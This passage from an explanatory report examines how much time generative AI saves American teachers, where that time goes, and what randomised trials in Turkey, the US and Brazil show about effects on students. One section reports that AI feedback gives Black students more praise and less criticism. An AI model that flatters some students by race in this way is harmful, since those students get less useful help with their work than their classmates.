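Teachers can also save more time by not checking what AI produces. In the ChatGPT trial, teachers who were less confident in their science knowledge saved more time. They may have had more to look up, so ChatGPT replaced more work, or they may have accepted answers that a specialist would have questioned. Poet and Aston warn that checking may be more work for these teachers. Only about half of the ChatGPT group found it easy to review what it produced. The trial can't show how much of the 25-minute saving, if any, came from skipped checks.

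### Time spent learning

Teachers spend time learning to use a tool before it saves them any. Suppose a teacher spends five hours on a course and failed experiments, then saves 25 minutes a week. She breaks even after 12 weeks, about a third of the school year. The 25-minute saving in the ChatGPT trial doesn't account for this learning time, because the researchers only started measuring in week six.

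Many teachers may stop using AI tools before the time they save makes up for the time they put in. In both English trials, teachers used the tool less as the weeks went by. This may not be a bad sign, since some had worked out which few jobs it was good for. In the ChatGPT trial, 78% of the group planned to keep using it for at least some lessons.

Poor tools and training reduce the time AI saves. Indiana's education department tried out five AI platforms in schools in 2023-24. Teachers praised the time they saved, but many had trouble with usability, gaps in the subjects covered and a lack of training, according to *Relief or displacement?* (2025), a study of how teachers use generative AI. Simple prompting skills also make a difference. ChatGPT's usual style was too dense for many 11- to 13-year-olds, and the teachers who adapted texts successfully had typically told it what reading age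 to aim for. Yet teachers in the trial rarely asked it to revise a disappointing first answer.

In a British poll, one in ten teachers said that AI had increased their workload (Kenney, 2026, *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*).

### Time spent on students' use of AI

AI also creates work for teachers, whether or not they use it themselves. Students can have a chatbot do their homework, and teachers have to prevent this, detect it or design assignments around it. In the Ipsos poll, 39% of all teachers had started to require more work by hand because of AI, 39% had started to require more work in class, and 13% had redesigned assignments so that students could or should use AI. More than half had used software that tries to detect AI-written text, and about half of those relied on it at least a little to decide whether a student's work was their own.

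None of the surveys estimate how much time teachers lose to students' use of AI, but even a small loss per student could cancel out a typical saving. An English teacher with 120 students who spends an extra minute per essay wondering whether the student wrote it loses two hours per assignment. Handwritten essays also take longer to read. Naber now has students do all their lab work in class, in front of her. She has also stopped giving extra credit for beach clean-ups, because students can use AI to fake the photos that used to prove they were there.

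When Humlum and Vestergaard asked Danish teachers what new tasks chatbots had created, the teachers mentioned detecting AI-written homework and adapting exams and assignments. In the 2026 version of the study, 10% of the teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring students' use and responding to it.

In its estimate of 5.9 hours saved, Gallup subtracts the extra time teachers spend when they use AI for one of the six tasks, but not the time they spend because their students use it. A teacher who avoids AI but spends an hour a week investigating suspicious essays counts as zero in an average over all teachers, even though AI has added an hour to her work.

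## Does the time saved go to students?

Most AI users in Gallup's October 2026 survey felt they had more time for what matters most to them, but their answers don't show how much of that time they spent on students. A teacher who saves an hour can spend it with students, use it to improve lessons, lose it to new duties or go home earlier.

The school timetable makes it hard for teachers to spend the time they save with students. Teachers mostly use AI outside class. One who finishes her worksheets half an hour early on a Sunday evening has to rearrange her week to give students that time, perhaps by doing Monday's marking on Sunday and keeping Monday lunchtime free for a student who is stuck. FutureEd's *The Teaching Profession* cites a survey in which teachers worked a median of 54 hours a week and spent a median of 25 hours teaching students. AI can reduce some of the other hours, but the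 timetable fixes most of the teaching hours.

The time saved is also small when divided among a class. The average AI user in the Ipsos poll saved about 1.8 hours (108 minutes) a week, which is about four minutes for each child in a class of 25, or less than one minute for each of an English teacher's 120 students. It could still make a real difference if the teacher spent it on the two or three students who need the most help.

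Students can also benefit from time the teacher spends without them, such as a saved half hour used to check that the easiest version of a Dust Bowl passage still mentions the farmers. And some of the work that AI takes over was already partly time for students. Cristi Ford points out in THE Journal's *AI Can Save Educators Time. Here's What It Shouldn't Take Away* (2026) that reading a student's work also helps a teacher notice misconceptions. A teacher who has a chatbot do her marking and spends the hour helping students one to one may therefore lose some of what she would have learned about their thinking from marking.

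### What makes educators feel they matter

Judging by the rest of Gallup's October survey, many respondents were probably thinking of students when they answered the question about time. According to Gallup, 85% of educators feel they matter a great deal when they help a student with a serious difficulty. Utecht reports that only 9% feel that way about paperwork. Trading paperwork for time with students would suit most of them.

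Only 35% of educators said they matter a great deal at their school. Among those who felt they matter little or not at all, 68% reported frequent burnout and fewer than half expected to stay in education long term, according to the Walton Family Foundation.

The survey measured everything at one point in time, so it shows only that feeling unimportant and burning out tend to go together. It doesn't show that AI reduces burnout by cutting paperwork, giving teachers more time to help students and making them feel they matter more. Burnout could make people feel that they don't matter, or a bad principal could cause both. Teachers can also feel that they matter to their students but that their school takes them for granted, and less paperwork wouldn't necessarily change that.

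Comparing how much AI users and non-users feel they matter would be a first check on the chain. The results Gallup highlights don't include this comparison, but they do include a similar one for creative production. Of educators who include it in their work daily or weekly, 42% say they matter a great deal, compared with 22% of those who never do. Even if AI users did feel they matter more, the reason might be that confident teachers in well-run schools are more willing to try new tools.

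Helping students more could also be tiring. Sparks (2026), in *Dealing With Students' Mental Health Is Exacerbating Teachers' Own Challenges*, reports that the more mental health and behavioural support teachers provide, the higher their risk of burnout. This is also a correlation, since teachers in troubled schools probably provide more of that support and have harder jobs in other ways. But it makes the last step in the argument doubtful, because an educator can find it deeply meaningful to help a child through a crisis and still be exhausted by it.

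### What the 2025 study says about the saved hours

Gallup's 2025 survey asked teachers how many hours AI saved them on each task. The claims about what they did with those hours are much weaker. The Walton Family Foundation (2025) wrote in its press release that teachers "can then reinvest" the six weeks a year "in other areas", which describes what they could do with the time. Gallup's estimate of 5.9 hours a week would be the same however teachers spent the time.

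According to TechSpot's *Majority of US teachers now use AI tools*, the time saved lets teachers give more nuanced feedback, email parents and create individualised lesson plans. These uses are plausible, but they are similar to tasks teachers were already using AI for. If a chatbot halves the time a teacher needs to email each parent and she then emails twice as many, she spends as long on email as before but reaches more parents.

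The Walton Family Foundation says it asked teachers, for its *Six Weeks* web page, how they would use freed time to better support students. The question is hypothetical and assumes that the time goes to students, so a teacher who would rather spend it at home has no obvious way to say so.

Gallup's surveys of workers in general give a small reason to doubt that the time saved goes to students. Frequent AI users say they spend less time searching and writing since they began using AI, but most report no change in collaboration. Collaborating with colleagues is different from helping students, but the result suggests that people who spend less time writing don't automatically spend more time with others.

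### Have teachers' working weeks become shorter?

If teachers were taking much of the saved time for themselves, their total working hours should fall. In its annual State of the American Teacher survey, RAND asks teachers how many hours they spend on all school-related work in a typical full week, including evenings and weekends.

| Survey | When | Average hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Spring 2023 | 53 |
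| RAND | Spring 2024 | 53 |
| Gallup | October-November 2024 | 50 |
| RAND | January-March 2025 | 49 |
| RAND | January-February 2026 | 50 |

The figures for 2023 to 2025 are from Steiner, Levine and colleagues' *Teacher Well-Being, Pay, and Intentions to Leave in 2025* (2025). The 2026 figure is from Sparks's *More Teachers Name Classroom Management as a Job Stress Than Low Pay* (2026), and the Gallup figure is from the Walton Family Foundation. Some accounts of the 2026 survey give 54 hours. According to NEA News' *Is Teacher Stress Declining?* (2026), that total includes an average of four hours in jobs outside the school system, so it shouldn't be compared with the previous year's 49 hours.

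AI may have contributed to the four-hour drop in teachers' weekly working hours between 2024 and 2025, since their use of it rose sharply at around the same time. Paid extra hours fell only from 4.6 to 4 a week, so more than three of the four hours were unpaid work. Faster planning should reduce unpaid evening and weekend work first.

But the drop is too big for AI to explain most of it. About 32% of teachers used AI weekly in spring 2025. To lower the average by four hours by themselves, they would each have had to work 12.5 fewer hours (4 ÷ 0.32). Even Gallup's generous estimates average only about two to three hours saved a week across all teachers, and the Ipsos poll suggests little more than one. Much of the drop may also have come before most of the growth in AI use, because the teachers Gallup recruited from RAND's own panel in autumn 2024 already averaged 50 hours a week. However,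 Gallup may have worded its question differently, which would make its average harder to compare with RAND's.

Chance is a further problem. Steiner and colleagues say they couldn't test differences between years for statistical significance, because they don't weight the surveys for that purpose. A rough calculation shows how large a change would stand out. RAND surveyed 1,419 teachers in 2025 and 829 in 2026. If teachers' hours vary with a standard deviation of 10, which is a guess, the margin of error for the change between those years is

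1.96 × √(10²/1,419 + 10²/829) ≈ 0.9 hours

before any allowance for weighting. The rise from 49 to 50 hours could easily be chance, and so could a fall of one hour, which is roughly what the Ipsos poll would lead one to expect if every saved minute shortened the working week.

Even a precise total wouldn't show AI's effect, because teachers' hours also depend on staffing, class sizes and how far schools have recovered from the pandemic. K-12 Dive reports growing layoffs in 2026 as enrolment declines and districts run short of money, and the remaining staff may have to take on more work. If hours stayed at 50, AI might have prevented a rise to 52, or teachers might have given all the saved time to their students, as supporters of AI hope. A fall to 48 would be good for teachers but wouldn't give students any extra help.

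RAND's findings on stress are also inconclusive. The share of teachers with frequent job-related stress fell from 62% in 2025 to 55% in 2026, but burnout rose from 53% to 57%, according to RAND's *Teachers' Stress, Burnout Continue to Outpace Those of Other Working Adults* (2026). NEA News reports that 32% of teachers ranked work outside contract hours among their top three sources of stress, and the same share named administrative work. Both shares were between 24% and 29% in 2025. AI is supposed to help most with these two burdens, but there is no sign yet that they bother teachers less.

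### Will schools fill the time?

Utecht argues that schools always fill "found" time with a new initiative, another data meeting or one more form. If AI saves teachers an hour a week and the school gives them an hour of new tasks, he writes, nobody has gained anything. His evidence is his own experience of schools, but the argument is plausible. A principal who knows that a lesson plan used to take an hour may hesitate to demand one for every lesson. Once a chatbot can write it in five minutes, the demand seems harmless, even though someone still has to check the plan, file it and read it.

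Many teachers already feel that schools ask too much. In Gallup's spring 2026 survey, 40% of public-school teachers called the standard expectations for excellent teaching only somewhat realistic, and 15% called them unrealistic. A school with many unmet expectations has plenty of other work to fill a teacher's free hour. Teachers also have little say in how that hour is used. In UMass Amherst Poll's *Annual Massachusetts Educator Survey Finds Teachers Want More Support* (2026), only 19% of nearly 1,200 public-school teachers said they had been involved in their school's improvement plan. The teachers surveyed also wanted more time for necessary tasks beyond classroom teaching.

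A district could also use the time saved to employ fewer teachers. If each teacher in a school of 40 saved two hours a week, the total would be 80 hours, about what two teachers are contracted to work. A district short of money might decide that the school can manage with 38. But the saved hours are scattered across 40 people's evenings, so nobody can use them to teach two classes. The remaining teachers would each have more students, and the extra marking could soon use up the time AI had saved.

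Utecht answers his own worry by arguing that refilling the saved time is a choice, so school leaders can protect it. He is partly right, because principals control many of the meetings and forms that fill a teacher's week. A principal who replaces the Tuesday data meeting with a homework room turns saved time into time with students. But districts and states set many of the requirements that principals must follow. Principals' record isn't encouraging either, since fewer than half of teachers told RAND in 2025 that their school tries to help them with work-life balance, according to Education Week.

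New duties can be worthwhile. If a school asks teachers to spend the extra hour phoning the families of students who have stopped attending, students are probably better off. Teachers also fill the saved time themselves, for example by making three versions of a worksheet instead of one. Utecht is most persuasive about new tasks that help neither students nor staff, but no survey has shown how much of the saved time these take up.

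### How to find out

A good study would have teachers keep time diaries before and after they adopt AI, and would include similar teachers who don't adopt it. The diaries would have to cover the whole working week. In the English trial of ChatGPT, teachers recorded how long they spent preparing science lessons, so their diaries showed that they saved 25 minutes but not how they used that time.

The table below uses invented numbers to show how such a study could work. Half the schools start using AI after the first set of diaries and the rest carry on as before. The last column shows the change in the AI schools minus the change in the others.

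| Hours per week | AI schools, before and after | Other schools, before and after | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and paperwork | 15 → 12.5 | 15 → 14.5 | −2.0 |
| Helping individual students | 2 → 2.7 | 2 → 2.2 | +0.5 |
| Meetings and other duties | 4 → 5 | 4 → 4.2 | +0.8 |
| Class teaching and the rest | 29 → 29 | 29 → 29 | 0 |
| Total | 50 → 49.2 | 50 → 49.9 | −0.7 |

In this example, AI saves teachers two hours a week. They spend half an hour of that on students and about 50 minutes on new duties, and they work about 40 minutes less. A survey of total hours would measure only the 40-minute reduction. Planning time would fall less for teachers who used the saved time to improve their lessons, so the researchers would also need to compare the lessons themselves.

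The researchers should assign whole schools to use AI or not, because schools usually decide whether to refill the time teachers save. If only five teachers in a building have the tool, the principal is unlikely to add a meeting because of them, and the study would miss the effect Utecht worries about. The study should also run for at least a full year, since schools may take months to notice that staff have spare time. It should compare the same weeks of the school year.

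Cheaper steps would help in the meantime. Gallup could ask AI users what they did with the time they gained, with "stopped work earlier" and "took on other duties" among the possible answers. RAND could publish working hours separately for teachers who use AI weekly and those who don't, and follow the same teachers from year to year. Researchers could also ask students whether their teacher has time to help them.

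## How does teachers' use of AI affect teaching and learning?

Most teachers who use AI say it improves the quality of their work. But a randomised trial in Turkey found that giving teachers an AI assistant slightly reduced their students' motivation, and lowered exam scores among students of lower-performing teachers. AI had better results in an American trial where it advised tutors while they worked with a student.

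### What teachers say about quality

In 2025 Gallup asked teachers how AI affected the quality of each task they used it for. Among those who used it to adapt materials to students' needs, 64% said the materials were better. The share was 61% for insights into students' results and 57% for grading and feedback. No more than 16% reported lower quality on any task.

Each percentage covers only teachers who used AI for that task, so, as with the time savings, it leaves out those who had given up on it. If Gallup asked only teachers who used AI for the task at least monthly, as it did for the question about time, the 64% is about 18% of all teachers (0.28 × 64) and the 57% is about 9% (0.16 × 57). Weekly users were often twice as likely as less frequent users to report "much higher" quality, perhaps because practice improved their results or because teachers who got good results kept using AI.

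Ratings like these can't show an effect on students. A teacher can see that a worksheet has clearer instructions than her old one, but not how much the same class would have learned from the old one. Some of what makes a worksheet effective is also hard to recognize from reading it, such as a question that addresses a mistake the class made earlier that week. The English trial of ChatGPT had the same limit, because its panel judged the materials and not what students learned from them.

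The Ipsos poll from spring 2026 suggests that many teachers don't equate better materials with better teaching. Of the 62% of teachers who had used AI for work, 72% said it had improved their materials, mostly "a little", and 28% said it hadn't. The poll didn't include an option for materials that had got worse. Those who reported an improvement were about 45% of all teachers (0.62 × 72%), but only 32% of all teachers agreed that AI was making them a better teacher, and 52% disagreed. So at least one teacher in eight said AI had improved their materials but didn't agree that it was making them a better teacher.

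### A trial in Turkish schools

Sungu, Lira and Duckworth measured the effect on students directly in a 10-week trial in a chain of private middle and high schools in Turkey in spring 2025. Their draft paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (June 2026), analyzed data from 193 teachers and 2,816 students in 14 schools.

The researchers randomly assigned 85 subject departments, rather than individual teachers, because teachers in the same department often share materials. According to *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, an essay on AI in schools, one group carried on as usual, a second received an AI assistant, and a third received the assistant plus emails that reported how much each teacher was using it and encouraged them to continue. Teachers with the assistant had an hour of training.

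The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and drew on a database of materials from Turkey's official curriculum. It had ready-made settings for tasks such as planning, homework, exams and correcting misconceptions, so it suited the teachers' work better than an ordinary chatbot.

The researchers measured intrinsic motivation, or wanting to learn something for its own sake, by asking students to rate how enjoyable, interesting and important they found each course. Students also rated their confidence. The researchers measured achievement with standardised exams set outside the school, so a teacher's generous or strict marking couldn't affect the results.

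The table gives the effects in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be compared. The last column shows the percentile at which the average student in the AI group would rank in the comparison group, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The average student in the comparison group is at the 50th percentile. The figures for lower-performing teachers come from *Efficient ≠ Good*, Kirschner's critical commentary on AI in teaching.

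| Outcome | Students | Effect of the assistant | Rank in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | All | −0.11 | 46th percentile |
| Exam results | All | No significant change | about the 50th |
| Exam results | Those of lower-performing teachers | −0.129 | 45th percentile |
| Confidence | Those of lower-performing teachers | −0.183 | 43rd percentile |

These effects are small. On an exam with a standard deviation of 15 points, 0.129 standard deviations is about two points. But a school that pays for an assistant and trains its staff to use it would hope for more than no change on average. Students of stronger teachers were not reliably harmed and may have gained slightly.

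Motivation fell more in the classes of teachers who were already heavy AI users. That is a little surprising, because a new assistant should change less for someone who already uses ChatGPT every day. Perhaps these teachers used the assistant more than their colleagues did.

### How solid is the result?

Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a survey, but the trial is less precise than its size suggests. It produced more than 14,000 pairs of one student and one course, about 165 for each department. Students taught by the same department tend to give similar answers, which raises the design effect. For groups like these, the usual formula is

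design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of observations per department and ρ is the share of all variation that lies between departments. If ρ were only 0.02, which is a guess, the design effect would be 1 + 164 × 0.02 ≈ 4.3, and the 14,000 observations would be worth about 3,300 independent ones.

The researchers also didn't measure motivation before the trial. With 85 departments, random assignment could have put a few more of the popular courses in the comparison group, and an earlier measurement would have let them correct for that. They did have earlier marks to adjust for when comparing exam results.

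Many students scored near the top of the exams, which left little room to measure further gains. The exams could also have hidden some harm, since a very able student can learn a bit less and still get full marks. If the stronger teachers had more high-scoring students, the exams could explain part of the contrast between stronger and weaker teachers.

The label "lower-performing" is also uncertain. It refers to teachers whose students had lower marks before the trial than their department colleagues' students. Some of these teachers may be good but assigned weaker classes. If so, the trial might show that AI-written materials don't suit struggling students, whoever teaches them. The finding is also based on fewer teachers than the overall result, so it needs to be repeated elsewhere before schools rely on it.

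As in the Aila trial, teachers in the comparison group could use any other AI tool. If many of them used ChatGPT, this trial may have understated the harm.

### Why might students have lost interest?

The researchers didn't observe lessons or analyse the materials that teachers made with the assistant, so their explanations are conjecture. Sungu suggested to Barshay that AI-generated material lacks the teacher's personal voice and that uniform lessons are "a bit more boring". Sungu also suspects that stronger teachers treat AI output as a first draft, while weaker ones use it unchanged.

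The assistant's records are consistent with this account but don't prove it. About two-thirds of conversations were about producing materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams, and only 16% were about instructional support such as correcting misconceptions or adapting work to different students. In the median conversation, the teacher wrote just two prompts. A teacher who asks for a worksheet, requests one change and stops may well hand it out unedited, but the records would look the same if she pasted it into another program and spent half an hour rewriting it.

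Kirschner goes further and argues that preparation is a central part of teaching. While choosing an example or ordering explanations, a teacher works out what the class already knows and where it will get stuck. If AI does this work, she arrives with a finished lesson but understands it less well. A history teacher who writes her own questions on the Dust Bowl has to decide what her students are likely to misunderstand about farming. If she downloads the questions, she may not notice those misunderstandings until a student asks about them.

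One objection is that teachers have always used textbooks and other people's lesson plans. If handing over preparation were harmful in itself, using a good textbook would be too. Kirschner accepts part of this, since he lists teachers' editions and colleagues' materials among the ways to outsource the thinking. But a publisher can edit a textbook and test it in classrooms before selling it, while the teacher may be the first person to read a chatbot's worksheet. The trial didn't compare AI materials with textbook ones, so it can't settle the argument.

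The teachers don't seem to have noticed that their students had become less motivated. Sungu and colleagues found that, on average, teachers' views on whether AI helps or harms learning didn't change, though those who had used AI heavily before the trial grew more pessimistic and those who had used it less grew more optimistic. This is a good reason not to take Gallup's 64% as evidence about students, since a teacher can be satisfied with AI while her students are losing interest.

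Sungu and colleagues call this a principal-agent problem, the economics term for when one person acts on behalf of another but has different interests. A school wants its students to learn, while the teacher also has to finish preparing lessons on Sunday evening. AI saves the teacher time immediately. If the lesson is duller as a result, it affects the students most, and the worksheet may never be identified as the cause.

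### Would the same thing happen in American schools?

The effects are unknown because there is little American evidence. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), found only 20 papers with strong evidence about cause and effect. None was a high-quality study of students in American K-12 schools, and very few were about American teachers.

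The pattern of use in Turkey probably applies to American schools better than the size of the effect does. The Turkish teachers mostly had the assistant produce materials, and American teachers also use AI most for preparation and worksheets. *The Classroom AI Reality Check* cites an Australian survey of almost 3,400 teachers in which three-quarters used AI to develop curriculum resources. If unedited materials caused the harm in Turkey, they could also cause harm in the United States.

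However, private schools in Turkey that follow one national curriculum differ from American public schools in many ways. The trial also gave the assistant to whole departments, including teachers who might never have chosen it. American teachers who choose to use AI themselves may be more interested in using it well.

Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o and follow instructions about style better. If students lost interest because the materials were poor, today's models should do less harm. But if the problem was that teachers thought less about their lessons, better models could make it worse, because a busy teacher has even less reason to change a polished worksheet. Sungu seems to lean towards the second explanation, judging from Barshay's account, but repeating the trial with a current model would provide better evidence.

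More trials are under way, though not in the United States. *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?*, from the research nonprofit Innovations for Poverty Action, describes a trial in 72 of the city's public schools, some of which received an AI tool for planning mathematics lessons. The trial's registration, *Complementing Teachers*, gives an end date of December 2027. In Lima, a trial registered as *AI in the Classroom* tests whether training primary teachers to use language models improves their teaching and their students' results. It also compares support from fellow teachers with guidance from the authorities, which could help show whether better training prevents the kind of harm seen in Turkey.

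### AI that advises the teacher

AI can also comment on what an instructor is doing, without changing the teaching material. The best-known example is Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to tutors while they help a student. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), the first version of the paper about the tool, describes the study as the first randomised trial of AI-supported live tutoring.

Tutors in the trial worked with students over text chat. Suppose a student adds 1/4 and 2/4 and writes 3/8. An inexperienced tutor might just type the right answer. An expert would be more likely to ask what the 4 on the bottom stands for, so the student sees why it doesn't change. Tutor CoPilot offers several strategies like the expert's. The tutor picks one and can edit the wording before sending it.

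The trial involved 783 tutors and 1,013 students from schools with many low-income families in a southern US district, according to *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Tutor CoPilot* that students whose tutors had the AI tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a mathematics topic. The gain was 9 points for students of lower-rated tutors.

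Wang and colleagues also analysed more than 350,000 messages and found that tutors with the tool asked more probing questions and gave less generic praise. This is useful evidence about how the tool works, and the Turkish trial has nothing similar. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year.

| | Turkish trial | Tutor CoPilot trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the AI | Teachers of whole classes | Novice tutors working by text chat |
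| When they used it | Mostly before lessons | During the session |
| What it produced | Mainly lecture notes, homework and exams | Suggested replies to choose from and edit |
| Overall effect on learning | No significant change in exam results | 4 points more likely to master a topic |
| Effect where the instructor was weaker | Exam results down 0.129 standard deviations | 9 points more likely to master a topic |

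Weaker instructors' students did worse in the lecture-notes trial and gained the most in the Tutor CoPilot trial. A plausible reason is that a tutor using Tutor CoPilot still has to read the student's mistake and choose a reply, and sees within seconds whether it worked. She could learn something about tutoring by doing this over many sessions, while a teacher who receives finished lecture notes gets no such practice.

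But the two trials differ in too many ways to prove that using AI to advise is better than using it to replace preparation. Tutoring by chat suits a language model because everything the student says is already in writing, whereas a teacher with 28 children in front of her can't stop to read four suggestions. It is also easier to help students master one topic than to raise their scores on a standardised exam. Wang and colleagues note that tutors complained of suggestions that didn't fit the student's grade level, so someone needs to check even a good tool's advice. A fair comparison would randomly give teachers in the same schools either a tool that writes lessons or one that comments on lessons they have written.

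AI can also give teachers feedback after a lesson. The National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ) describes a 2023 trial with more than 900 instructors and 10,000 students in an online Stanford course. An automated tool searched class transcripts for moments when the instructor built on a student's idea. For example, if a student suggests that plants might grow faster when they hear music, the teacher could have the class set up an experiment. The trial found that feedback from the tool could get instructors to build on students' ideas more often. However, the instructors weren't schoolteachers, and building on ideas is a sign of good teaching rather than a measure of what students learned.

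A Brazilian trial took place in a setting closer to an ordinary school. High-school students in the state of Espírito Santo used Letrus, a platform that gives AI feedback on essays, and their writing improved notably, J-PAL reports. Their teachers spent more time on individual feedback and instruction. Supporters of AI in American schools hope for this outcome. But the trial took place before ChatGPT existed, and the platform served one purpose, preparing students for the essay in Brazil's college entrance exam, so the trial doesn't show that a general chatbot would have the same effect.

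### Bias in AI feedback

Barshay has also reported that AI feedback gives Black students more praise and less criticism. A student who hears only that her essay is powerful doesn't learn that its second paragraph has no evidence. Over a year of essays, she would get less help with her writing than a classmate who received blunter comments.

A chatbot can only treat students differently if it is given some clue about who they are. A teacher who wants personalised feedback might describe the student's background, and a first name at the top of an essay may be enough. Leaving out such details removes the most obvious source of bias, although the essay might still contain hints.

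Individual teachers are unlikely to notice the bias, because each comment can look reasonable by itself and the pattern appears only when someone compares many of them. A school could test a tool by submitting the same essay several times, changing only the description of the student, and comparing the praise and criticism in the replies. It would need to use many essays, because a chatbot's answers vary even when the request is identical. The 57% of users who told Gallup that AI improved their grading and feedback had probably not made such a comparison. Teachers can be biased too, so the fairest test would compare the tool's comments with those students get now.

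### What teachers think

Teachers are much more negative about AI in education as a whole than about their own use of it. In the Ipsos poll, 9% said AI has a positive impact on K-12 education, 40% said it has a negative impact, and 49% said it has a mix of both. The question covered every use of AI in schools, and many teachers were probably thinking of their students' use.

Ipsos asked teachers how well statements about students' use of AI for schoolwork matched their own views. Fifty-five percent said the statement that AI is "mostly just a shortcut" to avoid work matched very or extremely well, and 54% said the same of the statement that AI makes it harder to learn critical thinking. Only 3% said so of the statement that AI helps students who are behind to catch up. Depending on the statement, 15% to 19% said they didn't have enough experience with AI to judge.

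Students' use of AI also makes teaching harder. In the same poll, 57% of teachers agreed that AI makes it more difficult to assess what students know, and 59% agreed that it erodes trust between students and teachers. Josh Kauffman teaches seventh-grade English at a virtual school in Alabama, so he can't move assignments into the classroom. In the NPR story carried by Michigan Public, he said he tells students he would rather have their typos than wonder who wrote the work.

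Some teachers think AI helps particular students. Ellie Rodriguez, a special education teacher in Florida, praised an autistic student for using AI to get help with an assignment he couldn't otherwise have completed, but she worries about students who can do the work without it. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 57% of teachers agreed that AI will make learning materials more accessible to students with disabilities, and the same share expected students' weekly use of AI to reduce their independent thinking.

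Many of the 559 educators the EdWeek Research Center surveyed in summer 2025 wrote that AI was undermining students' learning, Education Week reported. In November 2026, *Teachers Debate AI in Classrooms* (Langreo and Solis, 2026) found educators still divided over whether AI is a timesaver or a shortcut around learning. Both can be true, because AI can save teachers time and also let students skip the thinking.

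Trials of students' own use give some support to teachers' worries, but the results depend on how students use AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which Sungu also worked on, found that Turkish high-school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did worse once they lost access to it. A version designed to give hints largely avoided this harm. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that undergraduates who used AI as a tutor kept their gains a week later, while the gains faded for those who had it write for them.

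Teachers can influence which of these happens. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a benefit from AI that instructors had designed for their students. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* tested AI support in a mathematics practice program with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee. Students with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered more accurately. A teacher who judged the program by the number of questions attempted would have thought AI was hindering students.
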